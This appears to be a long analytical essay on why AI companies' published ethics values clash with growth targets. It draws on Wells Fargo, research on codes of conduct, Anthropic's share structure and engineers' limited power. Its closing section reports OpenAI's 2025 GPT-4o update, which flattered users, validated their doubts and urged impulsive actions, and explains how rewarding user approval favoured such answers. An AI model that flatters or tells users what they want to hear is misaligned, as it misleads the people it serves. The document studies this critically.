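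The rejoinder is right about the older experiments, but it does not show how often goals lead to cheating when people have the chance, and later experiments conflict with it. Welsh and Ordóñez (2014) gave 159 undergraduates a series of tasks for money. High goals led more of them to cheat, as Quartz reported in *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes the researchers' suspicion that repeated high goals wear down self-control.

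Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment on goals, using 101 participants over five rounds, and did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour. She divided participants among three kinds of goal, and only half of them knew in advance how their goals would develop. With about 17 people in each combination, she could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The case against launch targets in AI can rest on the claim that people with a demanding goal pay less attention to everything else. That is a more modest claim than the disputed one about cheating, and it has better support. Locke and Latham themselves said they had been among the first to warn of the dangers of setting goals.

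### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is a well-documented case outside AI. In its 2012 statement of vision and values, it promised customers, "We start with what the customer needs", but it judged branch staff by how many products they sold. It also reported the average number of products per household to investors as its "cross-sell metric", and growth in this metric affected some executives' pay.

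In its 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, Wells Fargo admitted that by about 2010, people in various parts of its retail division, the Community Bank, thought the sales plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. It also admitted that thousands of employees forged signatures, falsified records or used other illegal methods to open accounts, or sold customers products they did not need. According to the agreement, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation over sales practices between 2011 and 2016 and dismissed more than 5,300. Almost all of those dismissed or who resigned worked in branches.

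A 2016 order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, includes the bank's own estimate that from May 2011 to July 2015 employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of these, or one in 18, incurred fees, totalling about $2 million. The rest earned the bank no fees but counted towards employees' targets. Including credit cards, the total was more than two million accounts, and the CFPB fined the bank $100 million.

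Wells Fargo had tried to measure quality as well as quantity. It credited employees with some new accounts only if the accounts contained money, so employees moved customers' money into them without permission, a practice known inside the bank as "simulated funding". It credited them with a bill-payment account only after the customer had made a payment, so employees encouraged customers to make token payments. It also surveyed customer satisfaction, and some employees changed customers' telephone numbers so that the bank could not reach them for the survey. A company that pays AI teams for completed fairness reviews should expect milder versions of the same behaviour.

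Separate oversight did not stop the misconduct either. The Department of Justice quotes one internal investigations manager who called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004 and another who said in 2005 that it was "spiraling out of control". In 2012, the Community Bank's own risk officer wondered why the head of the division was preparing a plan that "we know isn't attainable". A colleague replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The bank's directors often had little information. According to JD Supra's *The Axe Falls on Wells Fargo*, the board's risk committee did not know how many employees the bank had dismissed until the bank settled with regulators.

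After 2012, the bank regularly lowered its goals mid-year, but staff still largely missed them. The misconduct lasted until 2016, when the Community Bank abolished product sales goals for its employees. The bank's chief executive later called the conduct "wholly inconsistent with the values on which Wells Fargo was built", ABF Journal reported, but Kerr would probably have said that it fit what the bank rewarded.

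The case is a problem for the view that staff mainly lack clear norms. Few rules are clearer than the one against forging a customer's signature, yet thousands of employees broke this or similar rules. But the case does not show that bonuses alone were responsible, since many employees feared discipline or dismissal if they missed their targets. Leaders set those targets and kept them after repeated warnings. *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the Department of Justice's settlement announcement, quotes a federal prosecutor who called the case "a complete failure of leadership at multiple levels". Supporters of the leadership view can agree with that judgement, as long as they count choosing targets among a leader's duties.

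The comparison is worrying for AI work because it probably takes much less pressure to make an engineer spend 4 hours on checks instead of 12 than to make a banker invent a customer's consent. The banker knew that he was committing fraud and risked his job, while the engineer may break no rule.

### How companies appraise AI staff

No official investigation has documented appraisal and promotion at AI companies in similar detail. Companies rarely publish their promotion records, and most of what researchers know comes from interviews and surveys. In 2021, Rakova and colleagues named misaligned incentives among the common obstacles to responsible AI. Two years later, Ali and colleagues described ethics workers who struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches.

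More recent evidence suggests that rewards for responsible AI work are still uncommon. Fewer than one in five of the product staff that Smith and colleagues surveyed reported clear incentives for responsible use, though the share may differ among the engineers who build models.

A better test would compare the careers of people who delayed a release over a possible harm with those of similar colleagues who shipped on time. If those who delayed were promoted just as often, the case for the rewards view in AI companies would be much weaker. The study would have to count people who left, because employees who expect to suffer for raising problems may resign before they come up for promotion. It would also need more than promotion records to account for people who stayed and said nothing, such as an engineer who saw a problem but released the model because a colleague had suffered for raising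 one.

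## The view that companies cannot govern their own AI ethics

Those who would solve the problem through leadership and those who would solve it through rewards both assume that executives are free to act. The fictitious lender's executives could write a limit into policy or cut the bonuses for loan growth. Structural critics doubt that executives have that much freedom. If they hold back a model because of a harm that costs the lender nothing, and miss their growth target as a result, investors may replace them and a less careful competitor may take the customers.

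On this view, a company keeps doing ethical work only while that work helps the business or costs little, whoever is in charge. Some critics conclude that companies need outside control. Others doubt that people who care about safety should work for these companies.

### Three beliefs that absorb ethics work

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied the people technology companies put in charge of ethics. They interviewed 17 people at well-known companies, each with more than 1,000 employees and at least a sizeable office in California. Most interviewees were team leaders or more senior staff with some formal responsibility for ethics. The researchers also did fieldwork, which included meetings where these "ethics owners" nearly always ended up discussing how hard it was to include any measure of ethics in annual appraisals.

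That complaint fits the rewards view, but Metcalf and colleagues traced the difficulty to three underlying beliefs that are common in the industry and that many ethics owners partly share. One is meritocracy, the belief that people succeed in technology because of their ability, and that this ability also equips them to solve other kinds of problem. This belief makes engineers the judges of harm. Interviewees sometimes described them as the people best placed to say whether a possible harm was technically realistic, which left them free to dismiss it. At the lender, a data scientist might decide that income explains the seven-point gap and close the matter before anyone has spoken to a woman the model would reject.

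Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A management consultant told the researchers that a company would have no issue with its AI if it had curated its data, checked for fairness and kept proper records. Moss disagreed in a 2020 seminar, and Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) quotes him as saying that many of the most intractable harms "arise from products that work exactly as intended". For example, a lender's fairness software would find nothing wrong if the lender approved creditworthy men and women at identical rates but sold them car loans at ruinous interest.

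The third belief, market fundamentalism, is that the market will recognise and reward the best products, so ethical practices have to cover their costs. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". The lender's reviewer would therefore do well to argue that the gap might lead to a lawsuit, but she would find it harder to make a case about harm to people who will never sue. An executive said that a company following rules which "kind of don't even exist" would be at a competitive disadvantage.

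Ethics owners need the cooperation of engineers and managers, so they tend to offer checklists and software that their colleagues find familiar. Metcalf and colleagues think this is partly sensible, but they worry that people will take a completed checklist to mean that ethics "has been done". They compare the danger with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed orderly procedures for accepting risk while growing used to evidence that something was wrong. Similarly, a lender that accepts a five-point gap in spring may see nothing unusual in a seven-point gap by autumn.

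Seventeen interviews cannot show how often these beliefs changed a product decision, and Metcalf and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether the new ethics work would succeed. They ended by asking whether the industry can be ethical without questioning the three beliefs, but did not claim that it cannot.

### Ethics washing

The charge of ethics washing is harsher, because it usually implies that companies only ever wanted the appearance of ethical work. Some people inside the industry partly agree. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Critics also suspect a political motive. At industry events in Silicon Valley, the researchers routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government regulation. A company with published principles and an ethics team can tell legislators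 that it is already dealing with the problem.

Intent to deceive is hard to prove, though, and a programme can achieve nothing even without it. Ali and colleagues found that policies, practices and outcomes were disconnected in companies where ethics workers were trying hard to connect them. Whether the lender's review was deceptive or a sincere effort that failed makes no difference to the rejected applicant, but it does affect the remedy. Giving reviewers more authority would help a sincere company but would probably do little for a cynical one.

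Outsiders also have little good evidence for judging a particular company. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch, or biases their own researchers have found, until someone else makes them public. A company that has quietly stopped ten harmful products can therefore look much like one that has stopped none. It could respond to the criticism by publishing cases in which a review changed or stopped a release, along with what the company gave up as a result.

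### What supports principles in medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, made a structural argument that does not assume companies act in bad faith. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he observed that AI principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. The medical principles are about as vague as the lender's "fair treatment", but they can still guide doctors because medicine has four other things that Mittelstadt thought AI development lacked.

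Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. The lender's engineer has no comparable duty to applicants, and her employer wants to make money from them. Medicine's long professional history also gives doctors a shared idea of what a good doctor does, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such tradition.

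Hospitals have established ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees that discuss difficult cases. In 2019, AI developers had few such methods with a track record. A doctor who betrays a patient may be sued or lose the licence to practise, but data scientists are not licensed.

The comparison may make medicine look better than it is, since a surgeon paid for each operation also has a reason to neglect the patient's interests. Some of the differences could also shrink, as engineers now have many more methods for building checks into MLOps, though there is less evidence that those checks reduce harm. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations than to that of individual professionals. His argument shows that principles fail without support, but not whether companies, professions or governments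 should provide it.

### Engineers who cannot act on their concerns

Employees who recognise an ethical problem often lack the power to fix it, so ethics training alone is not enough. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. The participants' concerns ranged from bugs, which engineers can often fix themselves, to military contracts, which they cannot cancel, and to whether their industry should exist. Many could not resolve their concerns because their employer's incentives worked against them or because they could not risk their income or immigration status.

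Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with AI and software engineers in start-ups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from what people say instead of testing a prior hypothesis. Their central category was "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers knew about the harms and often wanted to act, but five mechanisms stopped their awareness from affecting the result. The table applies each mechanism to the fictitious lender.

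| Mechanism | What happens | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility fragmentation | Engineers work at a distance from the people affected | The engineer who prepares the data never learns who was refused a loan |
| Compliance displacement | Tools and tick-boxes take the place of judgement | A completed fairness form ends the discussion |
| Incentive misalignment | Leaders reward speed over rigour | Bonuses depend on loan growth |
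| Financial displacement | Commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation over time | A reviewer who has lost several arguments stops starting them |
| Institutional skill mismatch | Engineers must make ethical judgements without training for them | A programmer chooses the fairness metric |

The University of Manchester, where the researchers work, reported that many participants described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place. Vlasceanu and colleagues call the result "compliance theatre", meaning that governance tools create the appearance of responsibility without ensuring it. They conclude that more ethics training will not fix the problem.

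The central finding held for every participant, whatever their experience or type of employer, which makes it harder to blame a few bad companies. But engineers may find it more comfortable to blame the organisation than their own silence, and their managers might describe the same events differently. One participant thought all the concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised", so some managers may never have had the chance to respond.

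These studies are good evidence that employees lack power, but a company could in principle give them more. Vlasceanu and colleagues recommend changing incentives and building interdisciplinary teams, and executives could do both. A critic who argues that companies cannot govern themselves also has to show that investors or competitors would force executives to reverse such changes.

The case for this view is stronger when the harm happens outside the company. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* (2026) argues that researchers whose civilian work ends up in military or surveillance systems often have no institutional means of influencing how others use it. Even a sympathetic manager may be unable to help them.

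### Stopped products and inside experts

Companies sometimes give up products for reasons other than a lack of customers. Google ended Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after its employees protested. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. These cases count against any claim that companies never hold back, though outsiders can rarely tell how much such decisions were due to ethical concern and how much to bad publicity or a disappointing product.

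Structural critics can agree with a company's decision and still object that the company was the one to make it. Jasper Jackson took this position on Astra 6.1 in the newsletter *Transformer*, under a headline that described scrapping the model as a good call that OpenAI "shouldn't be the one to make". If the company decides differently next time, the people affected will have no one to appeal to.

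Government regulation would still require experts inside companies. If a lender's three teams each defined fairness differently, a law requiring lenders to treat applicants fairly would not settle which definition to use. Even if a regulator chose one, someone with access to the model would have to check whether it complied. One of the ethics owners in Metcalf and colleagues' study had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening her company's clients. The need for this work is a reason to keep responsible AI staff, but not to give the company the final say. Many structural critics would be content for regulators to set the rules and company staff to apply them.

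### Anthropic's ownership

Another reply is that founders can design a company so that investors cannot dictate its decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a test case. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market listing in November, describes its ownership. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The table shows who holds its five classes of shares.

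| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
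| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no control over the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google hold 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but have no ordinary vote on those shares. If shareholder votes were the only reason companies neglect ethics, Anthropic would largely have solved the problem.

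The founders' share decides most general votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Until then, the public has to rely on the founders' judgement.

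The trust elects the other four of the seven directors and can remove them. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. The four trustees at the time of the filing were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also notes that the founders can overrule it if the employees support them.

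According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's IPO filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can appoint directors who care about safety, and those directors can supervise the executives who decide on releases, but this does not settle who may stop a model. The legal duty to balance three interests does not set a limit either, and it resembles a values statement more than a norm of responsible use, because two directors could balance the same interests and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

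Investors' money also influences a company even when it carries no votes. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of sales. They are spread over many years and revenue has been rising quickly, but Anthropic needs that growth to continue. A director who wanted to delay a major model would have to consider those commitments even if no shareholder could vote against her.

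The founders have their own financial interest. According to Lichtenberg, each owned about 240 million Class A shares. These were worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave each with shares worth about $4 billion.

Competition is an even harder problem, because redesigned ownership can protect cautious executives from being voted out but not from falling behind rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He also concludes that the company will not slow down on its own.

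Formal powers may also fail when someone uses them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Anthropic's investors have fewer votes than most, but its directors would still need employees willing to work under their decision. Before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported a comparison of the two companies that favoured Anthropic's structure, though not because it had resolved the tension between mission and money.

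### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in the race to build AI that can improve itself. He told *Time* that his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

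A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked such people to leave, arguing that the companies' safety efforts were not doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He accepted that shareholders, profit and competition constrain chief executives, but rejected the argument that each company or country must win because the others are worse. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time. He wrote that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved, and asked readers to reflect honestly on their own part.

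Bengio conceded that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. They may notice a danger months before an outsider could. A company can also replace an employee who leaves, perhaps with someone who objects less. If the most worried employees resign one at a time, those who remain may find it harder to raise a concern.

This argument for staying is weaker than it looks, because it can justify staying in almost any job. An employee should compare herself with her likely replacement. If she would catch three serious faults a year and the replacement would catch two, she prevents one by staying. She has to weigh that against any effect her work has in speeding up the next release, and against the good she could do elsewhere. Bengio has an interest in what employees decide, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds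 AI meant to be safe by design, and wants them to join such work. But LawZero also gives them somewhere to go, which many of Widder's engineers did not have.

Employees can also act together instead of simply leaving or staying. OpenAI's employees helped to reverse their board's decision in 2023 this way, and staff could put similar pressure on executives over a dangerous release. That would take a large group. Someone deciding alone can ask what would happen if she refused to approve the next model. If the company would delay it, she has power that she would lose by resigning. If the company would release it anyway, her main contribution may be to make the release look more careful than it was.

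## Whether published values change employee behaviour

A published statement of values can also make a company look more careful than it is, but it might still do some good if it made employees more careful. Some researchers expect such statements to improve behaviour, some consider them empty, and others suspect they make things worse.

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) explains how values could help. An employer cannot write a contract that covers every choice its staff will face, and it rarely notices small lapses. At the fictitious lender, a manager would struggle to prove that an engineer had rushed a fairness review. But if everyone there puts fairness above any target, her colleagues can disapprove of her without proof that would satisfy a court. Advertising the value may also attract people who already hold it. This only works if the company's leaders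 follow the value themselves. The sceptical reply is that any company can easily post a value on its website, so honest and dishonest companies will both do it.

To find out who is right, the lender could announce its principle against unfair discrimination to a random half of its teams and leave everyone's targets unchanged. The principle would have helped if those teams then held back more flawed models than the others, and done harm if they held back fewer. No difference would suggest that it had no effect, provided there were enough teams to detect a modest one. Comparing companies that have principles with companies that don't gives much weaker evidence, because the companies differ in other ways. The survey of product staff by Smith and colleagues, which found that AI principles went together with more responsible practices, has this weakness.

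### Advertised values and company results

Guiso and colleagues collected the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, listed on their websites in 2011. About 85 per cent of the companies had a section on values or culture. The researchers sorted the 50 most common values into nine groups. Innovation and related words appeared on 80 per cent of the sites, and integrity and respect on about 70 per cent each.

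They then looked for links with profit on sales, customer satisfaction, class-action lawsuits and Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. They found almost none, except that customers were more satisfied with companies that advertised integrity, perhaps because companies write these statements with customers in mind. Guiso and colleagues kept their main conclusion, that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant", in the 2015 journal version.

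Employees' opinions of their managers were more informative. The Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, had asked staff at 679 companies how far they agreed that "Management's actions match its words". Happy employees may give high marks to everything, so Guiso and colleagues controlled for the answer to a question that should have little to do with integrity, either whether the workplace was physically safe or whether employees could be themselves there. The table shows how results changed when managers scored one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between companies).

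| Outcome | Controlling for "physically safe" | Controlling for "I can be myself" |
|---|---|---|
| Tobin's q | 0.19 standard deviations higher | 0.47 standard deviations higher |
| Profit on sales | Higher, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| Share of staff in a union | 0.07 standard deviations lower, but not statistically significant | 0.24 standard deviations lower |
| Job applications per position | Lower, but only weakly significant | Higher |

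The link with Tobin's q held under both controls, but the result for job applications changed direction. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a thriving company can more easily keep its promises about pay and jobs. Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that only a field experiment could convincingly show that integrity improves performance. Managers also scored lower at listed companies than at similar private ones, a result relevant to Anthropic, which has filed to go public.

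In *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020), Donald Sull and colleagues compared the official values of more than 500 organisations with employees' experience of those values, using 1.2 million reviews from Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers. They gave each value more weight when a company listed fewer values. Innovation counted for 25 per cent at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, but 5 per cent at Quicken Loans, which listed 19.

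For each of nine values, Sull and colleagues calculated the share of employees discussing it who were positive about it. They then checked whether this share was higher at companies that emphasised the value more than others in their industry. All nine correlations were very weak and four were negative, roughly as one would expect if published values were unrelated to life at the company.

The statements could still have had some effect. A company with a reputation for dishonesty may add integrity to its list because it wants to improve, and its poor starting point would hide any good the statement did. Employees may also judge a company more harshly on a value it boasts about.

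Neither group of researchers measured ethical conduct directly. A lender can raise its profits and share price by treating borrowers badly, at least until a regulator notices. Lawsuits are a more direct measure of conduct, but people only sue over harm they know about. Employee reviews leave out most of the people an AI system affects. A woman the lender's model wrongly rejects has no reason to post on Glassdoor, and the staff who built the model may believe they work for an honest company.

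### Experiments with codes and policies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked participants to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Participants then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions on a programmers' forum.

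The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations. In one modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43 per cent) said they would write software to cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38 per cent). Because these groups are small, a rough calculation puts the code's true effect anywhere between a 13-point reduction in cheating and a 24-point increase. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the code could still reduce cheating by a useful amount.

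Participants in the control group of McNamara and colleagues' study had also heard that their new employer had strong ethical standards. The study in effect compared a brief values statement with a fuller code, so its results do not show whether either is better than saying nothing about ethics. It also measured what people said they would do, which may be more ethical than what they do at work.

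None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might learn more from notorious cases than from codes of ethics. That is possible, but the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

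Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argue that codes like the ACM's are too vague to guide engineers. An engineer can pick whichever value suits her plan, or finish the work and then find one that justifies it. Gogoll and colleagues want development teams to discuss ethical questions as part of their work instead of relying on a code.

Specific rules can also fail to change behaviour, so vagueness may not be the main problem with published values. In *Is Less More?*, Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,235 employees of an international technology company to read a 19-page anti-bribery policy in legal language, a two-page version, a one-page illustrated summary or nothing. The employees then answered questions about the rules and played a bribery game with real incentives. None of the three documents improved their knowledge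 or reduced corrupt choices.

This result suggests that leaders need to do more than write clear rules. But some employees may already have known the company's bribery policy, and reading a rule once is different from working under a release gate that enforces it.

Employees' choices in the game did follow their beliefs about what was normal in the company, but Köbis and colleagues did not assign those beliefs at random, so people who are willing to take bribes may assume that everyone else is too. An experiment in the doctoral thesis *Anti-corruption and compliance policies* comes closer to showing that such beliefs affect behaviour. An integrity course for Ukrainian law students had little effect by itself on how they played a bribery game. But some students, chosen at random, also learned that most of their peers had completed the course. They overestimated their peers' integrity and behaved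 more ethically. Since this improvement rested on a mistaken belief, it might not last once students see how their peers actually behave.

Asking people to sign an honour code has had some success. For *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018), researchers hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to make market research calls. The researchers secretly owned the telephone numbers, so they could see which calls the workers had really made. Each worker was supposed to leave five voicemails. Those who had to sign an honour code misreported 0.54 fewer calls on average. But signing had no effect on false claims for bonuses, which is what someone who thinks rewards outweigh values would expect.

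Some of the older evidence for pledges has been discredited. Burbano and Chiles cite a 2012 paper by Shu and colleagues, in which signing an honour code seemed to reduce cheating in the laboratory and false reports to an insurer. The journal retracted it in 2021 because someone had fabricated the insurance data.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on a company's AI principles. Bribery is probably an easier case, since most employees already know that it is wrong, while engineers can honestly disagree about which gaps in approval rates are unfair. A clear AI rule might therefore teach staff more than an anti-bribery policy does. That disagreement could also make the rule fail, if engineers follow their colleagues' example and ignore the document.

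### Having a code and enforcing it

In 2010, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, covering more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. *Effective, but not all the time*, a later experiment on how to design codes of conduct, reports that the meta-analysis found a negative relationship between having a code and behaving ethically. Companies may adopt codes because they have had a scandal or because their business offers many opportunities for misconduct, so the relationship need not mean that codes make people behave worse.

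*Effective, but not all the time* also cites research that links codes to better behaviour, including most of the outcome studies in a 2019 review by Babri and colleagues. In *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, Kaptein (2009) proposes that a code's effect depends on five factors besides its existence, including its content and how often the company communicates it. If so, an average across all codes can hide the difference that regular communication makes.

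Enforcement looks more promising. Meta-analytic results suggest that people behave better when a company strongly enforces its code, but *Good apples in good barrels* warns that this conclusion rests on a limited number of studies. The same paper argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If so, enforcement would be less effective at restraining a company's least careful engineers.

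For the lender, enforcement would mean that an engineer who skipped a fairness review faced consequences even if her model made money. This policy would change her rewards as well as what the company says. Evidence that enforcement works therefore supports the rewards view at least as much as it supports writing a code.

### Values that favour speed

Published values could also do harm if employees follow the wrong ones. The lender lists "speed" next to "fair treatment". Facebook's early motto was "Move fast and break things", and Amazon's leadership principles include "Bias for Action". At a company that values speed, a reviewer who wants two more weeks for a review has to argue against a stated value as well as a launch date.

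Values that praise speed may be common, though nobody has counted them properly. The most popular group of values in the study by Guiso and colleagues combined innovation with growth, performance, efficiency and results, so it does not show how many companies praised speed itself. Sull and colleagues found that fewer than 20 per cent of internet companies listed integrity, compared with 65 per cent of all the companies with official values. They also mention that Netflix lists "avoid rules" as a value and considers it critical to staying agile.

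A motto could plausibly make employees careless, but none of this evidence shows that it does. A critic who dismisses "integrity" on a website as empty words needs a reason to think that "move fast" on the same page has more effect. In the study by Sull and colleagues, employees did not rate companies higher on execution when those companies emphasised it. The obvious difference between the two values is that bonuses and promotions often reward speed but seldom integrity. In that case, the rewards may be causing the harm, and new employees may only learn from the motto what they would have worked out within a few months. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving different mottos to teams with identical bonuses.

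A value that favours speed can leave room for caution. Amazon justifies its principle partly by pointing out that many decisions are reversible. By that reasoning, the lender could change the layout of its website in an afternoon but should take longer over a credit model. Withdrawing the model later would not help an applicant who lost her job because she could not buy a car.

### Moral licensing

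Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. If employees also feel freer to do something bad when their company does good, its good deeds could make them behave worse.

For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's charitable giving. Telling them increased the share who shirked their main duties by 24 per cent. If 25 workers in 100 would otherwise have shirked, an increase of that size would make it 31.

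Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in their telephone-call experiment. Workers who learned about their employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, a slightly larger reduction than the honour code produced, and combining the two added little.

The wording of the donation message may explain the conflict. Burbano and Chiles point out that in a 2017 working version of List and Momeni's paper, the main results were statistically significant only when the firm said it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Workers who read this may have felt that they had given to charity themselves. The explanation is reasonable, but a significant result for one wording and an insignificant one for another do not show that the wordings had different effects. That would require a direct test of the difference.

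Burbano and Chiles also found that workers who said they volunteered for charities misreported more calls, which fits individual-level moral licensing. The closest parallel in AI would then be a company that congratulates its engineers on making the world safer, because that praise gives them personal credit. A company that only lists fairness among its values would be less likely to have this effect.

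Both results are also hard to apply to AI work. The experiments measured whether workers doing short online jobs cheated their employer. An engineer who rushes a fairness review may be doing what her employer wants, and the people she harms are strangers. One experiment therefore directly supports moral licensing, but a similar experiment contradicts that result, and neither tested this kind of harm.

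### Cynicism

A company that praises fairness but pays for speed may teach its employees to ignore what it says about ethics. The best evidence for this comes from another study, in which Burbano and Chiles surveyed about 200 full-time US employees. Participants imagined making calls that their supervisor could not easily check. Those who read that their employer was socially responsible said they were less likely to misreport the calls, but only if they believed the employer was really doing good.

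Disbelief therefore seems to remove the benefit of a good message. The cynicism argument requires a stronger claim, that disbelief makes people behave worse than if they had heard no message. Participants also formed their own opinions of the employer, and people who distrust companies may differ in other ways from those who trust them.

The link that Guiso and colleagues found between trusted managers and Tobin's q does not show whether employees behave worse when published values contradict their rewards. The study compares companies whose managers are more and less credible, and managers can lose credibility by breaking promises about pay as easily as promises about ethics. A proper test would compare two groups of employees with the same rewards, only one of which hears about values that those rewards contradict. Suppose that group behaved worse. A lender that pays bonuses for loan growth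 could then reduce the damage by cutting the bonuses or by deleting "fair treatment" from its website, but only cutting the bonuses would be likely to help loan applicants.

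## Cases where growth targets and stated values conflicted

Companies have not published a test like that, but leaked documents, court filings and one company's post-mortem record what a company had promised, which metric its managers tracked, who objected and who made the decision.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

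The problem began in training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal, which stands for qualities such as accuracy, but only 4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on approval. The table shows how each answer's total score changes with the weight given to approval.

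| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 | Honest |
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 | Honest |
| 37.5% | 6.5 | 6.5 | Neither |
| 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 | Flattering |

These scores are invented, but OpenAI's explanation follows the same logic. The company believes the update weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also suspects changes to the chatbot's memory and the use of fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Training could therefore produce a sycophantic chatbot without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

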